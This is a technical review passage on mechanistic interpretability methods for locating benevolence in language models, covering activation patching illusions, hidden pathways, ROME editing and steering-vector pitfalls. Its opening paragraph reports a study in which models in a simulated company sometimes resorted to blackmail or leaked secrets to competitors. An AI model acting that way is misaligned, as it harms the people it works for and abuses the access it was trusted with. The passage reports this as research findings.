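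Tests in which models take consequential actions can reveal behavior that questionnaires would not predict. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in a simulated company where models could send emails and read sensitive information. In some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to malicious acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets to competitors, even though they score well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgment.

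*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) has a design that would suit a steering study, because it presents each scenario twice. One version asks the model, as an observer, what would be right, and the other makes the model an agent and logs its action. A researcher could steer both versions with the same benevolence direction, at a strength chosen on other tasks. If steering changed the verdict but not the action, its effect on moral judgment would not have carried over to conduct. If it changed the action, the next step would be to repeat the test with scenarios in which the benevolent action breaks a rule, flatters nobody and involves no kind words.

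## How a successful intervention can point to the wrong place

Suppose a benevolence direction has passed every test so far: adding it makes the model give more, subtracting it makes the model give less, and the effect carries over to new tasks and answer formats. It could still be wrong to conclude that the model's benevolence is located there. The experiments show that a researcher can change the choice by intervening at that place. The model may ordinarily make the choice by another route, and the intervention could still work by creating a state that no prompt produces, or by adding a signal to the ordinary route at a point where the model never adds one.

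### Waking a dormant pathway

A researcher can limit activation patching to a direction $v$ of length one, so that only the part of the source prompt's activations that lies along $v$ enters the run on the target prompt:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + \left[(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})^\top v\right] v$$

A hypothetical component has two coordinates. The first is −1 when an option is selfish and 1 when it is benevolent, but no later part of the model uses it. The model adds the second to its score for the option, but this coordinate is 0 on every prompt. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from the benevolent state (1, 0) into the selfish state (−1, 0).

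| What the researcher patches | New state | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along the sum, $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Along the difference, $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, −1) | −1 |

The two states differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the sum is (1, 1). The prompts differ in the first coordinate, and patching along the sum carries that difference into the second, which affects the output. The patch therefore makes the model treat the selfish option as benevolent, although this component never influences the model's choices on its own.

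Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this illusion and found a case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went shopping, and Tom handed a bag to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing to this task.

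Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model give the answer the source prompt calls for. They trained one direction in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, and split each into a part that later computation uses and a part that it doesn't. The split is exact for the MLP, because the matrix that maps its 3,072 neurons to the 768-dimensional stream sends at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. For the residual stream, they approximated the split using what three of the later attention heads read.

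| What they patched | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers flipped | Stream: preference removed | Stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

"Preference removed" is the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, and a value above 100% means the average preference reversed. In the MLP, the trained direction removes almost half of the preference, while copying the whole state slightly strengthens it. Removing the ignored part from the direction eliminates most of its effect. In the stream, the effect survives both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found a working direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is strong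 evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP learned.

One recommendation is to search in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token position goes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does this and also avoids choosing subspaces by the size of their patching effect.

### The reply to the illusion argument

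Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that representations naturally extend into dimensions that the next computation ignores, so a direction with a large ignored part may simply describe how the model represents something. They also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the direction flips only 4% of answers, which they regard as a failure to locate anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

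The reply's main technical argument uses a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output equals $x$. The third value clearly carries the signal. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues show that if we remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, the patch raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original change. The check would therefore reject a faithful direction.

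This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. When rescaled to length one, it changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is again 5. Rescaling doesn't fix the check, because the supposedly illusory direction, the sum of the first two values, leaves the same remainder and also gives 5. Copying the whole hidden layer gives 5 as well, so neither check can tell the two directions apart here. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions' roles. Their argument relies on real models, in which attention heads and MLPs are separate components with different functions.

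Both checks are therefore better at casting doubt on a direction than at confirming that it is genuine. They work best when the patched component is separate from the pathway the model actually uses, as the MLP was in GPT-2.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why patching a trained direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. They prove that when a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, the sum contributes +1 and the difference contributes −1, so patching the whole state has no effect.

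The size of the possible excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between the way the state changes from prompt to prompt and the direction that the output reads. If all prompts share one such output direction, then approximately

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At 60 degrees, the best direction has 1.5 times the effect of the whole state, and at 80 degrees about 3.4 times. Training that rewards a larger effect pushes the direction towards this maximum. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained in the usual way changed the answer three times as much as the whole final state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They also found places inside the models where trained directions had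 an effect but copying the whole state had no significant effect.

By this standard, even the faithful direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a slightly inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state. That doesn't make it the wrong direction, but the higher percentage isn't evidence that it isolates the name's position more cleanly.

Most value directions are differences in means, which aren't trained to maximize their effect. If the state always changes along a single direction, patching along the difference in means has about the same effect as copying the whole state. Steering is less safe, because a researcher who tries many layers and strengths and keeps the most effective combination is also selecting for effect. To check a generosity direction, a researcher can compare its effect with that of copying the whole state, at the same layer and tokens, from a prompt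 on which the model gives more. If the direction raises the gift by $40 and the whole state raises it by $10, the paper should report both figures and shouldn't attribute the extra $30 to the model's normal processing.

### How often hidden pathways matter

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for anything inactive on natural inputs that affects behaviour under an intervention. To find out when interventions use such pathways, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen could switch them off and see which successful interventions had depended on them.

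On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of successes with trained directions depended mainly on the planted pathways, as long as the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. On verb agreement in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was at most 7%. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carried most of the natural signal, it still sometimes succeeded, and on the pronoun task it did so mostly through planted pathways. Studies of values face the same risk when a researcher removes a vocabulary direction and then trains a new one to move the choice, because this is the same kind of restricted search.

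Measuring how unusual the patched state is doesn't expose false successes. On the pronoun task, successes through a planted pathway were typically closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They limited each later neuron to the range it shows when the model naturally gives the same answer, then measured how much of the preference disappeared. This test separated false from genuine successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left that range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUC in the three larger models was 0.39 to 0.70.

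In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed the downstream test. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes from restricted searches on verb agreement failed. The test would miss nearly all pathways that keep each neuron within its usual range, so the true shares could be higher. Hidden pathways are clearly possible and training will exploit them, but there is little evidence that ordinary patches depend on them in unmodified models. Nobody appears to have run the test on a value direction.

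### Editing a fact where the model doesn't seem to store it

Changing a model's weights can mislead in a similar way. The editing method ROME changes a fact, such as which city a university is in, by altering one MLP layer. Researchers chose the layer by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name, restores some of the original activations and measures how far the right answer recovers. It seemed natural that the best layer to edit would be the one that stores the fact.

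In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results predict editing success, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At ROME's default layer, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

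These figures slightly exaggerate the point. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, for which success varied more, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the share of variation explained.

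Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers add. Makelov and colleagues later connected this to dormant pathways. In the middle and later layers of GPT-2 XL, they approximated ROME's edits with an intervention along a single direction, and almost all of its effect disappeared when they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. An edit can therefore make the model produce a new answer even when the edited layer never stored the old one.

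Causal tracing is meant to find where a model carries information, while editing tests where a change will alter the answer, so Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. If an edit or steering vector for a value works almost equally well at many layers, its success at the chosen layer is weak evidence that the value is represented there in particular. Researchers can check for this by repeating the intervention across layers, including those where the localization method found nothing.

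### Many directions with the same effect

Even at the right layer, the direction may be one of many that work. For small interventions, the change in a choice is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \alpha\, g^\top v$$

where $g$ is the direction in activation space that changes the choice fastest. Only the part of $v$ along $g$ matters. Suppose that several vectors of length one each have a cosine of 0.1 with $g$ and otherwise point in random directions. They all have the same effect, about six times that of a typical random direction in Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream. But their cosines with one another are close to 0.01, so they look unrelated. This makes it less surprising that earlier work cited in *Steerable but Not Decodable* found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behaviour.

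Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a more practical example in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*. They used two sets of vectors to steer a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write abstracts in the style of a particular scientist. One set came from the difference between the scientist's abstracts and neutral abstracts about the same papers. A trained network predicted the other set from three of the scientist's abstracts. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, yet a classifier recognized the author about equally often with either.

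But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar style, because the classifier relies partly on the topic. It identified the author of 53.2% of real abstracts, but also of 31.0% of neutral ones that the model had written without any information about the author. The predicted vectors also acted on all 36 layers, while the computed ones acted on only three.

Different vectors may still work through the same later components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compared refusal vectors from different methods and found that they acted through largely interchangeable circuits, or sets of connections between components. About 10% of the model's connections were enough to reproduce the steering effect. The shared circuit may therefore be a better candidate for where refusal is located than any one vector, but it may not be the circuit that produces refusal when the model isn't steered.

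A researcher can look for this problem by extracting the direction in a second way, or by removing the first direction and searching again, as Gilg and colleagues did when they found several working preference probes. If two nearly perpendicular directions shift the same choices, the researcher can compare their effects on new tasks and on unrelated values. If the effects differ, one of the directions may combine the value with something else. If they match in every test, the researcher can claim to have found a direction for benevolence, but not the only one.

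### Good places to read and good places to steer

The best layer for changing a model's behaviour can be far from the best layer for reading information, though researchers often steer where a probe works best. The function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, which make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms, worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens recovered the answers only at layers 28 to 32. Some function vectors steered the model to the right answer more than 90% of the time even though their vocabulary projections were incoherent.

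In ten of the study's 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens didn't reveal the answer at any layer. In three others, the logit lens revealed the answer but steering failed. A small neural network trained as a probe found the answer in five of the ten, so the information was there in a form that the logit lens misses. A function vector probably acts more like an instruction that later layers turn into an answer than like the answer itself.

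A probe can also easily read information that matters little to the model, such as the phrase boundaries that Elazar and colleagues removed from BERT. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on sequences of brackets and removed the dimensions from which a probe could read a distance. This hardly changed the models' predictions, while removing the same number of random dimensions did considerable damage.

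Steering tends to work better when positive and negative examples separate clearly in a model's activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested this with 38 datasets on six models. It found a correlation of 0.76 between how clearly the examples separated and how strongly the difference between their mean activations steered the model. In simulated data with a known direction, clearer separation also went with a more accurate estimate of that direction. But Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that the separation may have no role in the model's own computation. Clear separation is therefore a good reason to try steering with a direction, but it adds little evidence that the model itself uses that direction.

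A study should therefore report probe accuracy and steering effect for every layer it tested. If the two peak at layers far apart, the study should also state which one it used to locate the value representation.

### When adding and removing a feature have the same effect

If generous choices become more common whether a researcher adds or removes a feature, the likelier explanation is that either change disrupts the model's ordinary decision.

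Suppose that a model picks the generous of two options 20% of the time, and that an intervention makes it choose at random in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The new rate is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the rate rises from 20% to 38% whether the researcher adds the feature or removes it. A researcher who tried only one intervention would report that the feature promotes generosity if they had added it, or suppresses generosity if they had removed it.

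The researcher can test this explanation on other questions where the model picks the generous option 80% of the time. If the interventions only disrupt the model and make its choices more random, both should lower that rate to 62%. A feature that promotes generosity should still raise the rate when added and lower it when removed.

Increasing a feature and removing it can shift a choice in the same direction for reasons other than disruption. The feature might work best at its normal level, so that too much and too little both impair the judgment, or later components might overcompensate when it is missing. Setting a feature to zero can also be a larger change than it appears if the feature is usually active. Testing small increases and decreases around the normal level helps, because a real effect on the choice should usually reverse sign between them, even if the effects of large changes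 do not. Equally large changes to unrelated features, together with the checks for coherence and valid answers, show how much disruption to expect.

### What a paper can say

The table gives suitable wording for statements about a component at layer 14 that seems related to benevolence. Each statement should also name the model, the persona and the kinds of prompts tested.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
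|---|---|---|
| A probe beats strong text-only baselines on new topics | "We can decode which option helps others at layer 14" | "The model uses this to decide" |
| Steering changes the ratings of the text | "Steering makes the answers read as more benevolent" | "Steering makes the model more benevolent" |
| Steering moves choices with both signs, and controls do not | "Adding this direction makes generous choices more common" | "The model decides through this direction" |
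| A trained direction works, but copying the whole state does not | "We can induce generous choices at this site" | "This site carries the model's benevolence" |
| Copying the whole state moves choices, and the direction reproduces most of the effect | "The state at this site can affect the choice, and this direction captures much of that effect" | "Benevolence is located only here" |
| Steering or editing works at many layers | "We can change the choice at layer 14, among others" | "The model stores benevolence at layer 14" |
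| Several nearly perpendicular directions work | "We found a direction that changes the choice" | "We found the benevolence direction" |
| Adding and removing a feature have the same effect | "The choice is sensitive to changes in this feature" | "This feature promotes generosity" |
| Ablation changes ordinary choices in the expected way, and matched ablations do not | "These choices depend partly on this component" | "This component represents benevolence" |
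| Ablation changes nothing | "We found no sign that these choices depend on this component" | "The model does not represent benevolence here" |
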